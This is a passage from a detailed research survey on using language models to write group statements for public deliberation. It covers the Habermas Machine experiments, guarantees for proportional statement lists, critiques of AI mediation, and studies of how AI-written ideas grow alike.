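| Bowling Green comments | 41 | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

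The word-budget method did best on all four sets. However, on the weight-loss drug, GPT-4o scored higher when given none of the reviews than when given them all in a single request. It may already have learned in training what patients tend to write about the drug, or the scoring may favour typical opinions. Either way, a good score from a model is poor evidence that a list reflects these particular people. In the topic-only list for Bowling Green, GPT-4o made up a resident who thinks that "People complain too much".

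### When the predictions are wrong

The original theorem assumes perfect predictions, which no model makes. Boehmer and colleagues prove what remains of the guarantee when a model makes mistakes. Let β be the largest error in the model's predictions across all people and statements. If the writing is perfect, the guarantee weakens by up to 2β points on the rating scale. The error counts twice because the model can predict too low a rating for a group's best statement, so that the program passes it over, and too high a rating for the statement the program chooses for them instead. Flaws in the writing weaken the guarantee further and mean that a group must be larger to have a claim.

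Suppose 20 people would all give some statement a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. With perfect predictions, at least one of them is guaranteed a statement that they rate at 5 or higher. The guarantee falls to 3 if predictions can be wrong by one point, and to 1 if they can be wrong by two. Since 1 is the lowest possible rating, any statement would meet that last guarantee. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee more from the same predictions.

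This is the worst case, and results are usually better. In simulations with 60 artificial residents, the most careful version of the algorithm always produced a fair list when neither task had errors. With moderate errors in both tasks, 45 of 100 lists failed to meet the exact standard, and with larger errors all of them did, although by less than the theorem allows.

Real predictions are fairly good on average. In the first pilot, Fish and colleagues compared 600 predictions with people's actual ratings, and the predictions were typically within one step on a five-step scale. Boehmer and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with real votes from the Bowling Green consultation. For 43 of 51 residents, the average prediction was higher for statements they had voted for than for those they had voted against.

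Newer models probably do better, but an average can't show whether people like those eight have something in common. The model's errors may largely cancel out if these people are scattered across the town, but if they share a language or a way of life, the algorithm may fail them as a group. In the farming example, suppose the 20 who want to keep the fields write in a dialect that the model reads badly, and it takes their messages about "the land" as a wish for more green space. In the first round it writes a statement in favour of new housing around a park and predicts that all 20 would give it a 5, when they would actually give it a 2. The program then sets them aside and ignores their views in later rounds, so the model probably never writes a statement that reflects those views. The published list still looks proportional, because the program has matched every resident to a statement.

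The theorem does not reveal this because it uses one β for the whole population. Here β is at least 3, which makes the guarantee useless for everyone, even if the predictions for the other 80 are perfect. A town that knows only the average error would not notice the problem.

The developer's choices can cause such uneven errors. Fish and colleagues made their predictions with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences, partly because earlier research had found that models with that training were more biased towards the opinions of certain groups. Boehmer and colleagues list bias among the main risks of their method, because a model may misjudge people who hold a particular view, or may write fewer statements that express it.

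A town can check for this by asking residents to rate the finished list and comparing the ratings by language, age and neighbourhood. It should also let residents propose missing statements, because low ratings show that a group is unhappy but not what it wanted.

### Where the ratings come from

Even with perfect predictions, the proof takes people's ratings as given. If residents want more parking because nobody has offered them a decent bus service, a fair list will include a request for more parking. If a property company's advertising campaign persuades 20 people the week before, those 20 have the same claim to a statement as any other 20. The standard also considers how many people are in a group but not how much they stand to lose, so three tenants who would lose their homes to a new road are too few to claim one of the five statements, however strongly they feel.

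The proof also doesn't require participants to talk to each other. In both pilots, they answered a survey on their own. In the housing dispute, a discussion might reveal that the farmers mostly fear losing one particular field, and that most of the homes would fit on an old railway yard. A model could propose that compromise, but it would have to predict people's ratings from what they wrote before they had heard of it. Some of them might like it only after a neighbour had explained it, and people who think agreement matters because of the reasons behind it would consider that explanation the important part.

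An assembly could use the method twice, first to learn what residents want and again after its discussions to record the remaining disagreements. The two lists of statements might differ greatly, and both could satisfy balanced justified representation.

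## Experiments in which AI writes a group's shared statement

The Habermas Machine is probably the best-known AI system for writing a text that a whole group can endorse. Google DeepMind named it after Habermas for his work on how discussion can lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in seven experiments with people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

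### From private opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", and go through these steps:

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model receives all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member wrote.
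4. A program counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and keeps the winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners, usually four. The members rate and rank these themselves, and the program counts their real ballots in the same way.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rate and rank those.
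8. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the writing model further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the prediction model on those participants' rankings. The training data came from 2,473 people who discussed 1,630 questions.

The predicted vote mattered more than the extra training of the writing model, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team. In the same paper, the machine also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model given only written instructions. A town that simply asks a chatbot for a consensus statement is therefore not using the system that the experiments tested.

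### A vote among five people

Suppose five residents are discussing whether their town should build homes on its fields, and there are three candidate statements:

- **A:** The town should build on the fields.
- **B:** The town should build on the old railway yard, and use the fields only if it runs out of room.
- **C:** The town should never build on the fields.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
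|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Carla | B | C | A |
| Dev | C | B | A |
| Ewa | C | B | A |

The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time. Carla, Dev and Ewa prefer B to A, and Ana, Ben and Carla prefer B to C. B therefore wins both comparisons three to two, although only Carla ranks it first. If members could vote only for their favourite, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last.

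Sometimes the comparisons form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Schulze method then also counts indirect wins, such as A over C by way of B, and rates each chain of wins by its narrowest win. The designers chose this method because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model writes 16 similar statements.

However, the method lets a narrow majority override everyone else. If Carla changes her mind and ranks the statements as Ana and Ben do, A beats both B and C by three to two, so it wins even though Dev and Ewa put it last and nobody puts B last.

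*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system looking for common ground should give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Under its rule, 40 per cent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of other statements to it and that set contains more than 60 per cent of the candidates. Dev and Ewa are 40 per cent of the group and both prefer B and C, two of the three candidates (67 per cent), to A, so they can block A. Ana, Ben and Carla are 60 per cent, so they need a set with more than 40 per cent of the candidates. They all prefer A and B to C, so they can block C, which leaves only B.

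The veto depends on what the model writes. If it produced ten versions of A and one each of B and C, Dev and Ewa could no longer block A. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the mix of candidates broadly acceptable. They tested voting rules on preferences that ChatGPT made up for imaginary people, and the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did badly by their standard. Because the tests involved no real voters, it is still unclear how often the problem would arise in practice.

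### AI against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six. In each group, one randomly chosen member became the mediator, received training in writing group statements, and could earn a bonus of up to about half the base pay if the others preferred the mediator's statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, agreed with it more strongly, and thought it better argued.

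The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tend to prefer longer texts. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the same texts. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The researchers' summary of the article nonetheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, which is true only in the sense that its statements seemed less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

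The human mediators were motivated amateurs, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after criticism. The result therefore shows that AI can write a slightly more popular first draft than a member of the public with some training. A town deciding whether to replace an experienced facilitator can learn little from it. The machine was much faster, taking seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

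The critiques also improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques and then compare statements from a version of the machine that had received the critiques with statements from one that had not. These people preferred the statements that used their critiques.

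In these groups, members' criticism changed the AI's draft, and they liked the revised text better. This is useful evidence on the objection that people do not own a text that AI drafts for them. But members could not edit sentences themselves or see whose opinion a sentence came from.

### Whether groups became less divided

Before and after the whole session, participants rated their agreement with a position, such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was by the gap between the percentages of its members on each side. In a group of five, a three–two split gives a gap of 20 percentage points, a four–one split gives 60, and unanimity gives 100.

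The gap grew by about eight points on average in the three main experiments. One person changing sides in a group of five can widen it by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one in five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

The group statements seem to have brought people together, and not only by informing them of one another's opinions. To test this, the researchers had 372 other people read and rate the opinions of their group's members without seeing a group statement. These people were as divided afterwards as before.

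Members of this control group, which the researchers describe as exchanging views without a mediator, could not ask questions, answer objections or suggest compromises. The experiment therefore does not show whether the machine does better than an ordinary discussion. It may not show that AI was necessary either, because groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that mediation itself may have caused the convergence.

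It is also unclear whether convergence is a good result. A group can converge because its members have understood each other's reasons, or because they have seen which side is winning. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Members who had seen more statements leaning towards the majority were no more likely to move towards it, which is some evidence that they were not simply persuaded by repetition.

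### How much the minority's opinions counted

To find out how much weight the machine gave to minority opinions, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each proposal, they converted one sentence that agreed with it and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. They then placed every opinion and group statement along that line and calculated how much each side had influenced the group statement's position.

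People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the original statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. That weight probably rose because the original statements appealed mainly to the majority, so the minority criticised them, and the machine's revisions reflected that criticism.

These are averages, and Chooi and colleagues point out that they guarantee nothing to any particular group. The measurement is also rough, since people's positions on the line explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed with the proposal. The line shows which side a text leans towards but not which reasons it includes. A statement could move towards the people who want to keep the fields without mentioning that those people farm them.

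Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the machine may predict some people's rankings less accurately than others', a weakness that can also spoil a proportional list. They suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings. But that would add to the members' work, and a person who struggles to write may also struggle to check a ranking of 16 statements.

### An online assembly of 200 people

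Most participants came from a website where people take part in research for pay. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises lotteries for citizens' assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social and economic position, and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and all the groups discussed the same nine questions.

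Members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and division fell again. Every group had the same questions, so the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
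| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was stronger for prisons and asylum than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, though that rise could have been due to chance.

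Separate groups' opinions might shift in the same direction because they find the same arguments convincing, or because the same model writes for all of them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. That makes a strong bias less likely, but the check relied on the same rough measurement as the check on minority weight. Every group in the assembly also used the machine, so we can't tell how opinions would have shifted without it.

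The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no learning phase and allowed only three hours for nine questions. Nothing depended on the outcome either. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less honest when a real decision is at stake, for example by overstating their views to bring the group's statement closer to what they want.

### Trust in a machine that seems neutral

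Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned the results in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to a summary by the research group MINT, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood how it works. A participant who thinks the group statement is an objective summary may not realise that engineers chose the voting rule and what to train the models to do.

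Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm generated the group statements, so this kind of trust could have affected both the ratings and the convergence. Groups also converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement, which suggests that trust in AI is not the whole explanation, unless participants thought AI had written those statements too. Researchers could test the objection by showing the same statement to different people and telling half that AI wrote it and half that a person did.

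A newer DeepMind study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the worry. Groups of three chatted for five minutes about how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. The AI guided conversations rather than writing a joint statement. In the larger of the two experiments, 225 groups discussed one set of charities without a facilitator and two other sets with different AI facilitators.

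The AI did not significantly increase agreement, which was already so high that there was little room to improve. Most participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But participants' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, and they wrote slightly fewer messages.

The AI also affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other than they did on their own. The transcripts suggest that the AI made participants' unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. The researchers had not designed the experiment to detect such shifts, so other teams should check the finding. But it shows that a town cannot treat residents' satisfaction with an AI facilitator as proof that the facilitator is neutral.

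Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry more about the opposite problem, that people will distrust a fair result because an algorithm produced it. They recommend explaining to participants how the system works. That would help with both problems, because people who know about the voting rule can decide for themselves how much to trust it.

### The idea of democracy built into the machine

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design is based on a narrow idea of what deliberation is for. On this account, the designers misread Habermas, who thought people in a discussion should be open to agreement but did not expect them to reach it. Discussion can be worthwhile even if people find that their positions are irreconcilable. The machine cannot end with that result, so if it produces no agreement, it has failed.

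The designers reply that "common ground" can include disagreement. Tessler and colleagues write that people may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that the machine could produce statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the similar point that different instructions could make the machine highlight disagreement. This is plausible, but the researchers trained the models on what people endorsed, and none of the seven experiments tested whether the machine describes disagreements well. A town that wants such a description should ask for one and have both sides check it.

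Palomo Hernández also objects that members never argue with one another. They write two short texts, judge two sets of statements, and read everyone else's reasons only in the machine's wording. Sætra adds in Communications of the ACM that the researchers did not measure whether members came to trust or respect one another more. Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that people can be honest in private because nobody else can judge them, and that researchers still need to find out whether good proposals depend on personal ties. They also cite surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure.

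I find the objection stronger than the reply, because learning what other people think is different from having to answer them.

An assembly could avoid much of the problem by letting members talk first and using the machine only to draft a statement of what they discussed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before sharing them.

Two of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms are weaker. One concerns the questions used in the experiments. A language model generated them from 175 examples written by the designers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. This limits what the experiments can show, but Palomo Hernández accepts that a community could use the machine on its own questions. The other criticism, that the machine picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, was true of a 2022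 predecessor. The current machine uses rankings instead, partly because one person's "strongly agree" may not mean the same as another's.

Most of these critics agree that endorsement is not enough. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes their common demand as the ability to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents people. The Habermas Machine lets people contest a statement by critiquing it, but not trace how it represents them.

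### Whether vague statements win

A system that looks for wide approval might favour vague wording, such as "growth that respects our character". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Habermas Machine's statements. Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's lead designers, co-wrote the paper.

Their method measures vagueness by how much people disagree about what a text means in specific cases. A language model invents the cases, and another model plays 30 people with different backgrounds who judge whether the text would allow each one. If a share *p* of them say yes, the score for that case is 4*p*(1 − *p*), and the text's overall score is the average across all cases. Suppose the case is a block of forty flats beside the church. If 15 of the 30 say that "growth that respects our character" allows it, the score is 1,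 the highest possible. If 27 say so, it is 0.36, and if all 30 do, it is 0.

Dong and colleagues scored the vagueness of about 70 statements on each of eight topics and compared the scores with participants' ratings. Fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer statements, and more agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. In four Polis consultations in Taiwan and Austria, the researchers found no consistent sign that vaguer statements drew more support from both sides.

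This makes it less likely that the machine's statements were popular because they were vague. But the simulated people are only a rough substitute for real ones. The researchers compared the two only on 20 policies about speech at universities, where the correlation between simulated and human scores was 0.48. The study also cannot show that vagueness caused the lower enthusiasm, because the vague statements may have differed in other ways, such as length.

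These results may not hold for larger groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a machine writing for thousands of people could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They propose merging texts table by table, as supporters of AI suggest for Fishkin's trilemma, but the experiments included no group larger than five.

### Rival systems and the lack of replications

According to Palomo Hernández, only the machine's own designers had tested it as of October 2025. Dong and colleagues reanalysed the original data, which is useful but does not show whether new participants would respond the same way. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison with human mediators, preferably outside the UK and with professional mediators.

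Researchers have compared some newer methods with the machine, but without asking people to judge the results. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the machine on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, and used other language models to score its statements. Writing more candidates did not clearly help. On one measure, where lower is better, the score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50. A rival method that also selects from many candidates did better. The lack of a clear benefit from more candidates seems to conflict with the finding that the predicted vote was the most important part of the original machine. Voting among candidates may help only if the predictions are good, and DeepMind had trained its prediction model on thousands of real rankings.

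*Habermolt* (2026) goes further in reducing what people have to do. AI makes the mediator faster, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* gives each of them a personal AI agent that writes and ranks statements on their behalf. This might allow busy people to be represented in many more discussions. But it also uses AI in place of people who are available, and removes the part of the Habermas Machine that the experiments support best, in which people read a draft, criticise it and get a better one.

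### From policy proposals to visions

Every discussion in the experiments was about a proposal that people could accept or reject, and most of the measurements depend on that. Researchers can calculate how divided a group is, or the weight of its minority, only if its members are on two sides. If a town asks residents what it should be like in 2050, one may write about buses, another about jobs, and a third about being able to hear the birds. These answers contain no stated disagreement, so researchers couldn't use them to measure division or identify a minority.

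Residents can still rank and criticise statements, so those parts of the method could work for visions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention statements of shared values and party platforms as possible uses. However, predictions of residents' rankings would probably be less accurate. Someone's opinion on the voting age reveals a lot about how they would rank statements on that question, but if they write about buses in their vision, that reveals little about how they would rank statements on jobs. The researchers tested the machine on 12 topics kept out of its training, but these were also policy questions. The assembly's question on national pride was the closest to a vision, and even there members were judging a position that someone else had written.

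Endorsement also means less when a statement doesn't force a choice. A vision can include both better buses and quieter streets, leaving the council to find out later where they conflict. Dong and colleagues' results on vagueness don't settle this, because their analysis covered only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent. People who don't yet know what they disagree about may be much happier with a vague text.

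Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could have some groups write a vision with the machine and others with a professional facilitator, then ask members a week later what their vision implied for specific decisions, such as whether to allow a supermarket on the edge of town. If members who had endorsed the same vision gave conflicting answers, that would show they had agreed on its wording without agreeing on the future it described.

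## Measurements of whether AI-written ideas grow alike

Homogenization is the loss of variety across many people's texts. It can only be seen by comparing the texts, each of which may be good by itself. A group that endorses a vision cannot tell from its own text alone whether the next town has endorsed almost the same one. Researchers have made many such comparisons since 2024, mostly of metaphors, stories and short answers.

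People who worry about homogenization often run three claims together:

- A model repeats itself, giving similar answers whenever it gets the same request.
- Models from different companies give similar answers.
- People who write with a model's help produce texts that are more alike than they would have been without it.

For visions, the claim about people matters most, because few towns would publish a model's answer unedited. The model's repetition does little harm if residents rework the text thoroughly, but otherwise it becomes a problem as soon as a second town uses the same tool. The claim about different companies also matters, because it determines whether towns could avoid similar visions by choosing different suppliers.

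Some sameness is harmless, since two towns that both lack buses should both ask for them. Sameness is a problem when a vision leaves out what residents wanted, or would have thought of, because the model offered the usual answer first.

### How researchers measure similarity

Most studies use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, as the Habermas Machine's designers did when they measured how much the minority's opinions counted. Suppose three towns write one sentence each, and the software produces only three numbers per sentence (the numbers here are invented):

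| Vision | Describes a town's future | General good wishes | Everyday detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** "Our town will be a welcoming place where everyone can thrive." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **B:** "We will be a caring, inclusive community in which all residents flourish." | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **C:** "Our town will have a river clean enough to swim in and a bus after midnight." | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. To calculate it for two visions, researchers multiply the two numbers in each column, add up the results, and divide the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For A and C, the products are 9, 0 and 0, and both lists have a length of √13, so the cosine is 9/13, or 0.69. For A and B it is 0.98. A cosine of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Researchers often treat pairs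 above a chosen threshold, such as 0.8, as near-repeats, which here would include A and B but not A and C.

A and C score 0.69 even though all they have in common is that both describe a town's future. Without the first column, they would score 0. Real software produces hundreds of numbers or more, and nobody can label them this neatly, so researchers can't delete the part that comes from answering the same question.

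Deciding which differences count is also a value judgment. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity means little until the people affected say which differences matter to them, since texts with a wide vocabulary can still express the same idea. Residents might care most about whom a vision is for and what the town would give up to achieve it, and cosine similarity measures neither directly.

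### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests were based on real conversations with chatbots, and the settings allowed a good deal of randomness. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

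Responses from different models were nearly as similar to one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 from China and GPT-4o from the United States both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

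For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. For a stricter comparison, they used many of the original answers to pair responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

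Much of the measured similarity, though not all of it, therefore comes from answering the same request, as with visions A and C. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The two teams also disagree about the original paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two groups of answers, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and note what each compared time to. Ninety per cent mentioned a river, only 3 per cent mentioned weaving, and the rest were scattered over many other ideas. This refutes the description of two groups, but it makes the answers look even less varied, since one idea dominates instead of two. Time was an unusually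 favourable example for showing a lack of variety, though, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included friendship, food and travel.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as AI systems do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

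### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asks models for a single word and counts exact matches instead of using cosines. The October 2026 version covers 105 models, which answered 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named. For 28 of the 96 requests, one word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers. When asked simply to pick a word, models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The one-word limit doesn't explain this agreement, because oak was just as dominant when models could reply at any length.

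The census also compares the models with people. In an older survey, US students listed as many examples of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first one that each student gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. For trees, only 31 per cent of students began with oak. The procedures differed, and the students answered around 2004, but a gap this large is good evidence that models give less varied answers than people do, at least to short questions.

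In one of the two exceptions, a question asking for a country, 66 per cent of the students named their own, the United States, whereas the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. The students agreed because they lived in the same place, and students in Brazil would presumably have agreed on a different answer. Visions may vary between towns in the same way. Residents of one town may all mention a local river, which a model without local information would leave out. This makes the residents' comments alike but their vision different from those of other towns.

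Virtue is the category closest to a vision, and its most common answer, honesty, made up only 23 per cent of answers. Models may therefore vary more when naming ideals than when naming trees. But a one-word answer shows little about how a model would build a vision around honesty.

Newer models will not necessarily give more varied answers. Parikh found no overall trend across releases after separating small models from large ones. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while some recent Claude models became less so. Among 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning through a problem first, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first.

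### When people write with AI

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published the experiment that started much of this research in 2024. They gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged those writers' stories more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

Later experiments tested which part of the AI's help causes this. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through their most boring class. One group worked alone, a second saw five suggestions from GPT-4o before writing, and a third thought of their own metaphors and then saw AI suggestions for explaining them. The table shows how similar the average metaphor was to the rest of its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

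| Who had the idea | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer, without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| The writer, with AI help on the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested the ideas. When AI helped with the explanations, the explanations became more alike, but there was no detectable effect on the variety of the metaphors. For visions of the future, similar explanations would be a smaller loss than similar ideas, because towns could keep different aims while describing them in the same style.

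In the same experiment, other people rated the metaphors that drew on AI ideas as more fitting and better explained. The problem may therefore spread, because each writer has a reason to accept the suggestions even though the whole collection becomes less varied. Towns are in the same position, since each wants a good vision and none is responsible for keeping it different from its neighbours'.

Without AI, non-native English speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. When AI suggested the ideas, this difference was no longer detectable. Some of the non-native speakers chose to work with the AI in their own language and have the result translated. Their metaphors tended to be the most varied of all, though the evidence for this is weaker. This result is another reason for towns to let residents write in their own language and translate afterwards.

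Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed each story through a chain in which one participant planned it, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. People did every job in some chains, GPT-4 Turbo did every job in others, and in the rest people did one job and GPT-4 Turbo did the others. The experiment involved 333 people and 427 story versions.

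Readers rated the AI chains' stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35, but they were far less varied. On a scale where higher means more variety, the human chains scored 0.53 and the AI chains 0.19. Two AI chains that had no contact with each other both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as a replacement for his lost daughter. Adding people to an AI chain helped in some jobs much more than in others:

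| What people did in an AI chain | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revised the text | 0.40 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewed the text | 0.21 |

People who only commented on a finished draft added almost no variety, because the AI made the changes. Residents would have the same role if their town let a model write its vision and then invited comments. The Habermas Machine also asks members to comment on a draft instead of editing it, but it starts from opinions they wrote themselves, so their role is closer to planning. People who revised the text themselves added the most variety, although their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of these four arrangements. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting people do the planning. That may be the wrong priority for a town, which has more reason to care whether the vision is its own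 than whether readers find it creative.

Both experiments used older models and had people write metaphors or fiction. A university application essay is closer to a vision, since applicants say who they are and what they hope to become. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites research in which AI-written application essays varied less than human ones and most resembled essays by wealthier applicants. If visions follow the same pattern, poorer towns would lose more of their own style, because the common style would be further from it.

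### Why models give similar answers

One explanation is that a model trained to predict the next word gives high probability to common continuations. Sourati and colleagues argue that this makes rare expressions and unusual ways of reasoning less likely to appear. The training text also over-represents English speakers and people in wealthy countries, so the common continuations are often ones they would write.

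Word frequency alone can't be the reason, though. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92 per cent of the vegetables in the census and potato less than 1 per cent. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the answer the models gave most often was also the one most common in general use.

The training that follows seems to matter a great deal. Before developers train a model on people's preferences, they usually have it imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Parikh tested several open models after each step of their training. With OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the favourite of the 105 models rose from 23 per cent before fine-tuning to 54 per cent after it. The later steps, including training on preferences, raised it only to 57 per cent. Part of the jump came from the model learning to answer questions, which it could not yet do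 before fine-tuning. Even then, it gave the favourite the highest probability among the likely answers in 68 per cent of categories, so fine-tuning seems mainly to have made the model settle on answers that it was already likely to give.

Other researchers attribute more of the effect to preference training. Kirk and colleagues, whose study Parikh cites, found that it reduced variety compared with fine-tuning alone. One possible reason is that developers train models with automatic scores that rate quality on a single scale. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and found that such scores matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed. A model trained on these scores may learn to avoid answers that some people love and others dislike, though Jiang and colleagues did not train a model to test this. In a vision for a town, those answers could include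 the proposals that make it distinctive.

It is less clear why models from different companies are so alike. Developers may train them on the same sources or on text generated by other models, but they rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

How alike AI-written ideas are can vary with how the models are trained. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same underlying model but trained them differently afterwards. In the census, one is fairly conventional and the other is the third most unusual of the 105 models.

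### What restores variety

The simplest remedy is to raise a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Rios-Sialer cites research in which this reduced coherence faster than it increased originality. Jiang and colleagues tried a method meant to avoid that problem, but most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8, and they concluded that developers also need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody had shown that the method increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence against other remedies that users could try.

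They tested one of those remedies by rewording the request for a metaphor in five ways. One version told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and another told it to avoid whatever most models would say. With these versions, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the metaphors whose idea was clear. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were still good.

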